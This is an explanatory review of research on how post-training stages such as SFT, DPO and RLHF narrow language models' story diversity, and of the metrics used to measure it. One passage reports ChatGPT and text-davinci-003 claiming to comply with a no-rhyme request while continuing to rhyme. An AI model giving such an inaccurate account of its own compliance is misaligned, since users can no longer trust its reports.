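# Which stage of post-training narrows a language model's creative range

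## The stages of post-training and how variety is measured

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from everything before it. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, papers, code and other text. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions, answers questions and declines some requests. When asked for twenty stories on one theme, the assistant tends to write close variations on a single story. The pretrained model writes more varied stories, but they are generally worse. Post-training has several stages, and researchers have attributed the loss of variety to different ones.

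Judging between them requires knowing what each stage does to a model and what each measure of diversity counts. The choice of measure matters because, on the same story prompts, one common measure can more than triple over post-training while another falls by well over half.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It continues whatever text it is given, so it responds to the opening of a ghost story by writing more of the story. If the prompt is only the request "write a ghost story", it may well add more writing exercises, since on the web such a line often appears in a list of them.

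That picture fits older models better than recent ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that is useful here because the institute released its data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore already trained on some assistant-like text, so using it as the starting point for a comparison probably understates the total effect of assistant training.

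Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many papers call instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model on next-token prediction, but it now learns to predict only the response, given the prompt. Because the model learns to imitate these responses, it matters who wrote them, and often other language models did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the SFT data for Olmo 3's "Think" variant, which reasons at length before answering, came from only two models. The data for the "Instruct" variant, which answers directly, came from a wider set of models that included three versions of GPT.

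Preference optimization comes next. It uses judgments about which of two responses is better. The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They take a copy of the base model, add an output that produces a single number, and train this reward model on pairs of responses until it tends to give the higher number to the response that people preferred. For summaries of Reddit posts, they had about 64,000 such pairs. Then the SFT model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model to produce responses that score well. A KL penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original SFT model.

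Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without the reward model used in RLHF. It uses a set of response pairs fixed before training and makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. RLHF instead trains the model on responses it has just written.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for post-training, added a last step under the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Here a program checks the answer: the sum is right or wrong, the code passes its tests or fails. No program can check whether a ghost story is any good, so whatever RLVR does to fiction is mostly a side effect. (Olmo 3's version also covers some general chat, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

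Tülu 3 and the Olmo models after it use SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The older order was SFT, reward modelling, then RLHF. A column headed "RL" in a table of results can therefore refer to RLHF or RLVR, which are quite different. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts both Llama 2 Chat, a product of RLHF, and Tülu 3, whose last stage is RLVR, under that heading. The stages also don't always form a single sequence, since Olmo 3's Instruct branch starts its SFT from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model.

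Harmlessness training is seldom a separate stage in these sequences. Developers mostly teach a model to refuse or soften harmful content by adding safety data to the stages above. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, lists safety data as part of the SFT mix. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data list for Olmo 3, in which a safety set called CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of roughly 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of roughly 150,000 preference pairs.

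Even so, the refusals appear early in post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a safety test. The rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after Instruct SFT. DPO raised it somewhat, and the final Instruct model's rate was 3.9%. Nearly all of the change came with SFT, which also introduced the chat format, the assistant's voice and a couple of million examples on other subjects. If stories become less varied between the base and SFT checkpoints, the refusals or any of these other changes could be the reason, and comparing released checkpoints cannot separate their effects.

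### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

A model can be repetitive in two ways. It can give much the same response each time it gets the same prompt, or it can give similar responses to prompts that have little in common. Kirk and colleagues put both into formulas. For each of N prompts they sample a set of K responses; call the set for prompt i Oᵢ. Let D be any measure that turns a set of texts into a diversity score. Then, for a model π:

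within-prompt diversity of π = (1/N) Σᵢ D(Oᵢ)

across-prompt diversity of π = D({y₁, y₂, …}), where yᵢ is the first response in Oᵢ

They used 500 prompts, with 16 responses to each. The first formula scores each set of 16 responses and averages the 500 scores. The second scores 500 responses together, one from each prompt.

A model that answers every request for a sea story with a tale about a lonely lighthouse keeper has low within-prompt diversity. If the keeper also appears when users ask for a detective story or a war story, the model has low across-prompt diversity too. A model that always told the same story for a given prompt, but a very different story for each new prompt, would score near zero within prompts and high across them. Across-prompt scores are usually higher simply because the prompts differ, so it makes sense to compare models on either measure, but it makes little sense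 to compare one measure with the other.

### What goes in for D

The oldest choice counts words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a set, divided by the total number of n-grams. "The sea was calm" and "the sea was wild" contain six word pairs between them, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. The trouble is length. Longer texts reuse words, and *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) showed the score dropping sharply as texts grew, both in real language and in artificial sequences. The usual remedy is the expectation-adjusted version (EAD), which divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number one would expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of size V:

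EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both average this over n from 1 to 5. The correction is weak when V is the full vocabulary of a modern model. If V is 100,000 and sixteen stories total 15,000 tokens, the expected count is about 13,900, so EAD is only about 8% higher than the plain ratio. Real prose repeats itself far more than random draws do, so much of the length effect probably remains.

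A second approach is to compare meanings. An embedding model, most often a version of Sentence-BERT (SBERT), converts each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. The score is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction.

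Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a third measure from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. Put the similarities between n texts into an n-by-n table K with ones on the diagonal, divide every entry by n, and find the eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ of the result. These are never negative and sum to 1, so one can treat them like probabilities and take their entropy (a measure of how evenly they spread):

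Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Take four stories, where A and B are identical, C and D are identical, and neither of the first two resembles either of the last two. The table then consists of two blocks of ones with zeros elsewhere:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After division by four, each block contributes one eigenvalue of ½ and one of 0. The entropy is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, and the exponential of log 2 is 2. Four stories, effectively two. Other sets of four give these values:

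| Four stories | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unlike them | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unlike one another | 1 | 4 |

The Vendi score's advantage over mean distance shows up when there are many plots. In a large sample spread evenly over m unlike plots, mean distance is close to 1 − 1/m, so going from 8 plots to 16 raises it only from about 0.88 to 0.94, while the Vendi score doubles. But in most studies of language models, the similarities in the table are the same SBERT cosines used for mean distance, and Karouzos and colleagues rightly warn that agreement between the two scores doesn't independently confirm a result.

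The fourth measure tests for contradiction with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over both orders and all pairs, and subtract the result from 1. A score near 0 means that the texts all imply one another, a score near 1 means that they are unrelated, and a higher score means that they conflict on balance. This measure is the least convincing of the four for fiction. The classifier handles sentences, so the procedure pairs the first sentence of one story with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. Two stories with the same plot will be counted as contradictory if one hero is ten years old and the other is sixty.

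### When the measures disagree

Karouzos and colleagues scored Olmo 3 on WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit. Between the base model and the final Think model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who saw only the EAD scores would conclude that post-training had made the stories far more varied.

Their explanation is that post-trained models vary the wording while saying the same thing. For example, "The old keeper lit the lamp and waited for his daughter's ship" and "An ageing man kindled the beacon, watching for the vessel that carried his child" tell the same story with almost no words in common. A second reason is probably that EAD pools all the n-grams in a set, so a story that repeats its own phrases lowers the score even if it resembles none of the others. Base models are prone to this repetition, especially with cautious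 sampling settings. With looser settings, the base model's EAD on these prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while its SBERT distance rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Part of the apparent lexical gain from post-training may therefore just reflect less repetition within each story.

Other models besides Olmo also combine a rich vocabulary with heavy repetition. *SlopBench* (2026) compared the vocabulary of recent models with that of human writing of the same kind, and every model's was more varied than the human average in every domain. For emails, where the model and human texts are closest in length, the models scored between 107.3 and 149.8 on a standard index of lexical diversity, and people scored 101.5. Mistral Large ranked near the middle of the models on that index but scored 91.2 for repeated openings.

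The cleanest test of whether these metrics match what readers notice is in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020). Crowd workers were asked to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. The two sets had similar variety of wording but very different variety of content. For endings to short stories, ratings by other people correlated with the true label (high or low variety of content) at 0.85, SBERT distance at 0.77, and distinct n-grams at 0.57. For replies to Reddit comments, all three did worse (0.63, 0.59 and 0.34). Embeddings are therefore clearly better than distinct n-grams at measuring variety of content, and people are better than both. However, these responses were only about a sentence long, and an embedding model has much more content to blur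 together in a 700-word story.

*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports the opposite for word overlap, with strong correlations between human diversity ratings and both overlap and cosine measures. The two results may be compatible, because the 2025 paper compared ways of sampling from a model. Tevet and Berant found that when sampling temperature varied, distinct n-grams tracked it better than human raters did, which they took to mean that temperature mostly changes form. Word counts look accurate when the wording is what changes, but post-training changes much more than wording.

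For whole stories, the most useful check is in D K and Hatzel's *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026). Annotators saw a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. Two annotators agreed on 86% of 100 triplets. Three automatic methods matched the annotators 77% to 82% of the time, which is respectable but not great given that chance is 50%. The best method used a language model to extract themes, actions and outcomes, then embedded those. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) abstracts stories further. It uses a language model to reduce each story to a graph of characters and events, removes the names, and estimates how many edits separate two graphs. This measure matches human judgments of structural variety better than semantic measures do.

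*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found little correlation between seven automatic measures and human ratings of short stories, and EAD had a weak negative correlation with originality. But the raters scored stories one at a time, and a set of unoriginal stories can still be varied. The result is therefore stronger evidence against EAD as a measure of creativity than as a measure of diversity.

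Quality can also bias human ratings of diversity. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant noticed that people gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but bad, so they had to ask about quality first and then tell raters to ignore it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same bias may have affected its three raters per set, who rated one training method as less diverse than its automatic score indicated. This matters especially for comparisons with base models, which write the weakest stories.

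### What a comparison of stages has to control

Comparing a base model with a chat model is difficult because they cannot sensibly be given the same prompt. A chat model needs a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A base model needs a document to continue or a few worked examples. Given only an instruction, it may drift off task, and this counts as diversity. Adding examples may make its stories resemble them. Shypula and colleagues ran three prompt formats, with and without examples, to see how much this mattered. D K and Hatzel dropped the comparison because the Olmo 3 base model did not produce coherent stories or keep to the word limit. Their sequence therefore starts at SFT and cannot show what SFT itself removed.

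Sampling temperature is easier to deal with. It flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before the program draws each token. Kirk and colleagues set it to 1, and Karouzos and colleagues set it to 0.6, which suits chat models but slightly understates the base model's diversity. Across fifteen tasks, switching from the recommended settings to the matched ones reduced the base model's SBERT diversity by 11%. The Think model lost 62% at SFT, so temperature does not explain that drop, though it could easily obscure a small difference between two later stages.

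Response length complicates these measurements. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that post-training tends to lengthen responses, which can lower the model's diversity score on both n-gram and embedding measures. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that sources of human writing with longer texts also looked less diverse. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity among instruction-following models and suspected the long outputs were the reason, so their main comparison, which found RLHF less varied than SFT, uses summaries. The direction of the bias also depends on the training recipe, since Olmo 3's preference data for the Instruct branch deliberately favours concise answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that length does not explain their results, but their check compares average length and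 average diversity across tasks. It does not show how measured diversity changes when one stage makes the stories for a given prompt longer or shorter.

Removing bad outputs can also lower measured diversity, which is a problem of interpretation more than of technique. For example, a base model might write sixteen stories. Ten are competent and fairly alike, with a distance of 0.3 between any two. The other six are gibberish, each at a distance of 0.8 from every other story. The mean distance between pairs is 0.61. If training turns the six into competent stories of the same sort as the ten, the mean falls to 0.3. Measured diversity roughly halves, although the good stories are as varied as they were.

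Shypula and colleagues built a measure around this. Their effective semantic diversity counts only variety among acceptable outputs. For code, it is the share of samples that both run and behave differently from the others. For stories there is no such test, so a language model judges both the quality V of each story, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the similarity Sim of each pair. The distance between stories g and h becomes:

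d(g, h) = V(g) × V(h) × (1 − Sim(g, h))

They applied it to 100 creative writing prompts. Preference-tuned models scored 2.39 standard deviations lower than SFT models on the judge's plain distance, which leaves out the quality terms, but 1.48 higher on lexical diversity and 1.54 higher on the quality-adjusted score. Preference tuning therefore helped on the quality-adjusted score, the measure closest to what a user wants, which is different stories worth reading.

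The adjusted score can rise after preference tuning even if the good stories become less varied, because the formula multiplies by quality twice. If average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the distance between stories falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.15 to 0.24. For code, Shypula and colleagues could look at the valid programs alone, and they found that preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. They report no equivalent analysis for fiction.

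Karouzos and colleagues made a similar split on six tasks with checkable answers, measuring diversity first over all outputs and then over only the correct ones. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained among the correct outputs, compared with less than 10% on one coding test. Because the figures differ so widely, neither is much of a guide to stories, where the split also depends on someone's judgment of which ones are good.

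## Early reports and the first controlled comparison of SFT with RLHF

The belief that RLHF makes models repetitive spread in 2022, partly because of a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one of its models. The pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, had compared text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model, with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) collected cases in which text-davinci-002 gave the same answer over and over. The post's original title included the phrase "due to RLHF". Eleven days later, janus published a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently not used RLHF on text-davinci-002.

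### A model that kept giving one answer

The simplest case was the question "are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. davinci's replies varied widely. janus first suspected overfitting. OpenAI's training examples probably included tactful replies to controversial questions, and "are bugs real?" might resemble those questions enough to trigger the same reply.

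That explanation seemed incomplete when janus generated "greentexts", stories in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot. The narrator kept walking out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training examples probably included few such stories, and fewer with this ending, so janus concluded that the narrowness had spread well beyond the kind of text used in training.

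Asking for random numbers gave a cleaner measurement. When the prompt asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a strong peak at 97. Rewording the prompt often changed the top number, but that number still received between 10% and 70% of the probability, compared with about 1% under an even spread. One prompt, which imitated a Python interpreter session, restored a fairly even spread, and text-davinci-002 did better on it than davinci. Putting the same code inside a chat format undid much of the improvement.

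Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answer about bugs. At 1.9 the text soon became nonsense, but it followed the usual answer until the first nonsense word. janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue. After most small edits, and some large ones, the text returned to the same ending, once word for word. janus called these endings attractors and found none in davinci, even at low temperature.

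Janus picked these examples because they were striking, and the post gives no estimate of how often an ordinary prompt has this effect. It also includes prompts on which text-davinci-002 wrote varied continuations. Questions and instructions were the most likely to produce the stock answers.

### How OpenAI had trained it

janus explained the error frankly in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022): the assumption was common, it fitted the behaviour, and after months of conversations with dozens of people nobody had contradicted it. OpenAI then published a list of training methods. It had made text-davinci-002 with something it called FeedME, which was SFT on two kinds of examples: responses that people had written, and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the RLHF model, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*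 also explains.

Although OpenAI updated the weights with SFT, the narrowness may have come from the examples used for training. A reader of the correction asked Jan Leike of OpenAI which models had written the top-rated samples, and he answered that it was a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if any. Some of those earlier models may have been trained with RLHF, so SFT could have copied a narrowness that RLHF had created. FeedME also selects for what labellers like, even without a reward model, because it keeps only the outputs they rate 7 out of 7.

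janus had two other examples, and both really did come from reinforcement learning. One was a summarization model that OpenAI had deliberately trained too hard against its reward model, until it forced every Reddit post into one template, misspellings included. The other was an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a GPT model that staff had accidentally overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story opening they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case the model couldn't get there smoothly, so it inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can collapse fiction onto a single scene. It comes from a training accident with an unusual reward, though, and says little about RLHF at ordinary strength.

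### The reply, and what it measured

In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture repeated some of the tests and included the RLHF model text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023) reports that this model did not have the peak at 97. On another random-number prompt, the base model had the most concentrated probabilities of the three. Across four such prompts, the models had no consistent order of concentration. The post also corrected the choice of base model, after commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both instruction models from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci.

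The greentext result also looked less unusual. Of ten continuations from davinci, six had someone leaving, three repeated endlessly and one did neither. This weakens janus's best example from fiction only slightly, because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes any model more predictable, and used davinci, the wrong base model for this comparison.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from SFT. RLHF's KL penalty keeps the trained model's probabilities close to those of its starting point, and two distributions that are close enough must have similar entropy. SFT usually has no such penalty. The researchers admitted that this bound on the change in entropy might be too loose to matter in practice. They also suggested that samples from RLHF models probably hadn't caused the collapse in text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-003 had not collapsed.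 That doesn't follow, because OpenAI released text-davinci-003 after text-davinci-002. The samples must have come from earlier models, whose behavior nobody outside the company could examine.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised the best objection in the comments: the post measured next-token entropy, but a set of stories can be repetitive even when no single token is predictable. A model may have many options for each word and still end every story at a wedding. Gwern suggested comparing embeddings of whole texts. One of the researchers had already tried that and given up after finding that the embeddings put similar completions far apart. So by early 2023 the argument about RLHF and creative range rested largely on tests with random integers, which are easy to measure but very different from stories.

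### Chat models that insisted on rhyme

In the same comments, Gwern offered evidence from poetry, reporting that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 would hardly write verse without rhyme. When explicitly told not to rhyme, they responded that they were complying and kept rhyming. When Gwern tried waka, a short Japanese form, text-davinci-003 avoided rhyme but produced only unusable greeting-card sentiment. By contrast, text-davinci-002 readily varied its topics and even switched to other forms. Gwern roughly ranked davinci as the most diverse, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003. Gwern at first thought GPT-4 was easier to steer away from its default style, but later withdrew that judgment.

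This ranking is more informative than most of the early reports because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shared a base model. It suggests that SFT narrowed the poetry somewhat and RLHF narrowed it further. But it is one skilled reader's impression, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the two models had learned from the same examples. The models could have learned to rhyme during SFT, if most of the example poems rhymed, or during RLHF, if raters usually chose the rhyming poem of a pair, perhaps because rhyme is easy to notice. The resulting poems would look the same either way, so identifying the stage responsible requires testing poems stage by stage, as researchers later did.

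A third possibility, which has become more important with time, is that a model can imitate ChatGPT's habits without going through RLHF itself. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern points out that ChatGPT's writing is now all over the web, and that other developers use its outputs to write, rate and revise their own training data. Someone who looked only at the imitating model might blame its SFT stage, or even its pretraining, for habits that came from ChatGPT's RLHF.

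All these reports are hard to interpret because a finished product differs from its base model in many ways at once: the training method, the examples, who wrote them, the raters and the amount of training. OpenAI disclosed few of these details and, during the discussion of the 2023 post, was removing access to code-davinci-002. One commenter on janus's correction had already suggested training models by different methods on known data.

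### Three ways to use the same starting model

Kirk and colleagues did that in work they first released in October 2023. They began with LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and a dataset of about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. SFT on those summaries gave them the first model to test. For the second, they trained the SFT model further by RLHF, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small, limited steps. The reward for a summary y of a post x was:

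R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − 0.05 × KL(RLHF model ‖ SFT model)

RM is the reward model's score, and the second term is the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05.

The third arm, best-of-16 sampling, involved no further training of the language model. The SFT model generated sixteen summaries of a post, and the reward model selected the one with the highest score. This arm was useful because best-of-16 and RLHF share a reward model but use it differently. A loss of variety in both would suggest that the preferences learned by the reward model were the cause, whereas a loss in RLHF alone would make the training procedure the more likely cause.

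To judge quality, they had GPT-4 compare each summary with one written by a person. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same for Reddit posts and for news articles, which the models had not seen in training. To measure diversity, they scored sets of sixteen summaries within and across prompts.

### How much variety RLHF removed

Within prompts, the RLHF model was much less diverse than the SFT model in both wording (EAD) and meaning (SBERT distance). Across prompts the difference had the same direction but was much smaller. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference on either. Kirk and colleagues give the LLaMA results only as bar charts, but they repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, another family of base models from Meta, and for those they print the numbers. These are the SBERT distances, averaged over three ways of splitting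 the Reddit data into training and test posts:

| OPT model size | Within prompts: SFT | Within prompts: RLHF | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: best-of-64 | Across prompts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
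| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

RLHF removed between 69% and 87% of the within-prompt distance. The drop was most extreme in the largest model, whose EAD fell from 0.79 to 0.07. Sixteen copies of a single summary would score roughly 0.06, about a sixteenth of what one summary scores alone, because the copies add no new n-grams. The largest RLHF model was therefore in effect writing the same summary sixteen times. This figure may partly reflect how Kirk and colleagues trained the model, since they tried fewer learning rates for some of the largest ones to save computing time. The LLaMA drop also seems to have been milder, judging by the range of values in their plots. Still, the within-prompt result is hard to dismiss because it held at every size and in both model families.

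The across-prompt result is weaker. Kirk and colleagues describe it as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model write similar text whatever the input, the effect janus had described. They found a small drop for LLaMA. But in the OPT models, the gap is 0.10 at the smallest size, between 0.02 and 0.05 at the three middle sizes, and absent at the largest.

### What best-of-N rules out

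For LLaMA, best-of-16 had about the same across-prompt diversity as SFT, or slightly more, on the word and embedding measures. Kirk and colleagues infer that the reward model alone cannot explain RLHF's across-prompt drop. This is correct in the limited sense that choosing summaries by these learned preferences need not make a collection of them more uniform. The OPT results give weaker support, because best-of-64 was slightly less diverse than SFT at every size and less diverse than RLHF at 6.7 billion parameters.

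The main results don't support taking the inference further, because they include best-of-N only across prompts, where the loss of variety was small to begin with. Within prompts, where RLHF removed most of the variety, they compare only RLHF and SFT. Adding best-of-N there may have required too much computation, since producing sixteen best-of-16 summaries for each of 500 posts means generating 128,000 summaries.

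The other reason is that best-of-16 applies far less pressure than RLHF can. Choosing one sample out of sixteen can make any given output at most sixteen times as likely as before. Suppose one summary in a hundred uses some stock phrase, and the reward model always gives those summaries the highest score. About 15% of sets of sixteen will include such a summary (1 − 0.99¹⁶), so the phrase will appear in about 15% of the chosen summaries. Reinforcement learning on the same reward has no such limit and could raise the share from 1% to nearly 100%. The best-of-N result therefore shows that mild use of the reward model does fairly little harm to diversity across prompts, but it leaves open whether the strong within-prompt loss comes from the raters' preferences, the strength of the optimization, or both.

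Kirk and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty, which keeps the RLHF model close to the more diverse SFT model, from 0.01 to 1.0. Higher penalties reduced within-prompt diversity and generally produced worse summaries, even though staying closer to the SFT model should preserve variety. They offer no explanation. The result is hard to reconcile with the theoretical argument in the 2023 post, which relied on this penalty to protect the model's entropy.

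### From Reddit summaries to fiction

Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for uses that need variety, such as story generation. That is a reasonable guess, but neither of their tasks was fiction. A Reddit post largely determines what its summary should say, so sixteen good summaries of it should be similar, and some of the variety that RLHF removed was probably error. No source text constrains a story in this way. RLHF might reduce variety more in fiction, because there is more to lose, or less, because raters might reward several kinds of story.

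Their second task, following general instructions, is closer to what chat models do. It showed no difference in diversity, which may be partly because the outputs were long. The training data may also have contributed. They used models released by the AlpacaFarm project, whose SFT model was trained on responses written by text-davinci-003, the OpenAI RLHF model that Gwern found so hard to steer away from greeting-card verse. If those responses were already narrow, the SFT model would have learned to imitate them, leaving less diversity for further RLHF to remove. The result therefore doesn't establish whether RLHF was harmless or the SFT model had already absorbed the effects of OpenAI's RLHF.

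The summarization experiment avoids this problem because its SFT summaries came from Reddit, but it has a different one. The main comparison includes no diversity score for the base model, so it shows how much diversity RLHF removes after SFT but not how much SFT had already removed. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, nonetheless cites Kirk and colleagues among its support for the statement that the loss of diversity does not occur in SFT models. Kirk and colleagues found that SFT models are more diverse than RLHF models, but SFT could still have caused a large loss of its own. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) later reported that SFT by itself often makes a model's outputs converge in meaning, and that the problem gets worse as models get larger.

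### Varied tokens and varied texts

In the 2024 workshop paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues set out to cover every step in one controlled series of models. They measured how SFT and then reward-based training changed the diversity of the model's next-token predictions and of its complete outputs, and found that the two steps affected the two kinds of diversity differently.

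The distinction answers Gwern's objection to the 2023 post, and a simple example shows how much the two quantities can differ. A model that always tells the same story, but chooses evenly between two synonyms at twenty places, has twenty bits of entropy and can word that one story in 2²⁰ ways, over a million. A model that chooses evenly among sixteen opening words, each with a single possible continuation and its own plot, can tell sixteen different stories but has only four bits of entropy. Over a 200-token story, that averages 0.02 bits per token, so the second model looks completely collapsed at nearly every step.

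This finding helps explain much of the early disagreement. janus mostly showed the probabilities of individual tokens, the 2023 reply measured the entropy of a single number, and Gwern judged whole poems. A model could change on one of these and not on the others, so the observations may be compatible even where the conclusions conflict. The finding also means that one stage may reduce diversity in the next word and another in the plot, which matters more for fiction.

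Karouzos and colleagues read the paper as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward-based step. They also object that earlier work of this kind did not separate the training method from the data used with it. The criticism also applies to Kirk and colleagues, whose SFT model learned from summaries written by people, while their RLHF model learned from its own summaries and people's judgments of them, so the method and the source of the text changed together. Soon afterwards, *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared released checkpoints on fiction and found losses at both SFT and DPO.

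## Stories traced through released checkpoints

Outsiders can compare the Allen Institute's OLMo checkpoints stage by stage, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes the release, which also includes the training data, code and logs. Each checkpoint has the same architecture, tokenizer and pretraining as the one before it, so if the SFT checkpoint writes varied stories and the DPO checkpoint doesn't, something in the DPO stage reduced the variety.

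As in the summarization experiment, though, the training method and the data change together. DPO also starts from a model that has already been through SFT, so these checkpoints can't show what DPO would do to a base model. And the institute released only one model per stage, so every result also reflects chance differences between training runs.

Two groups have compared stories generated by these checkpoints. Both found that the last stage, RLVR, changes little. They seem to disagree about whether SFT or DPO reduces variety more.

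### Fifty stories for each of 53 prompts

For *Mind the Gap*, Max Peeperkorn and three colleagues also used WritingPrompts. They chose prompts that at least 50 people had answered and removed the offensive ones, which left 53 prompts with 50 human stories each. Every model wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens for each prompt. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and, at each step, excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of the probability.

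The researchers traced two models, OLMo 7B 0724 and the newer OLMo 2 7B, through their post-training stages. *OLMo* (2024) describes the older model's recipe as SFT on Tülu 2, a public instruction dataset, followed by DPO at a quarter of the SFT learning rate. OLMo 2 7B adds RLVR as a third stage.

To keep the base models on task, the researchers added the first 20 tokens of a human story to each prompt, using a different story for each of the 50 samples. This made the comparison fairer, but it also raised the diversity of the later checkpoints, because a chat model that would have opened all 50 stories in the same setting had to continue from different openings. The measured losses in diversity are therefore probably smaller than the true losses.

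The researchers measured diversity among stories written for the same prompt, using Vendi scores computed from n-grams and from embeddings, plus a third measure of how widely the embeddings spread. Diversity fell at SFT and again at DPO, and RLVR had little effect. They base their stronger conclusion, that DPO is mainly responsible, on two measures that pool the stories from all 53 prompts and compare them with the human-written ones.

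The first measure is recall, which *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) developed for image generators. An embedding model turns every story into a point. Each of the language model's stories is the center of a sphere that just reaches the third-nearest of that model's other stories. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Precision is the share of the language model's stories that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the human stories.

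In a simplified example, stories are points on a line, and each is the centre of a sphere that reaches only to the nearest story from the same source. The human stories lie at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a chat model's stories lie at 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. The human spheres have a radius of 2 and contain all five of the model's stories, so precision is 1, which means the model's stories are plausible. The model's spheres have a radius of 0.1 and contain only the human story at 4, so recall is 0.2, which means the model writes only one kind of story.

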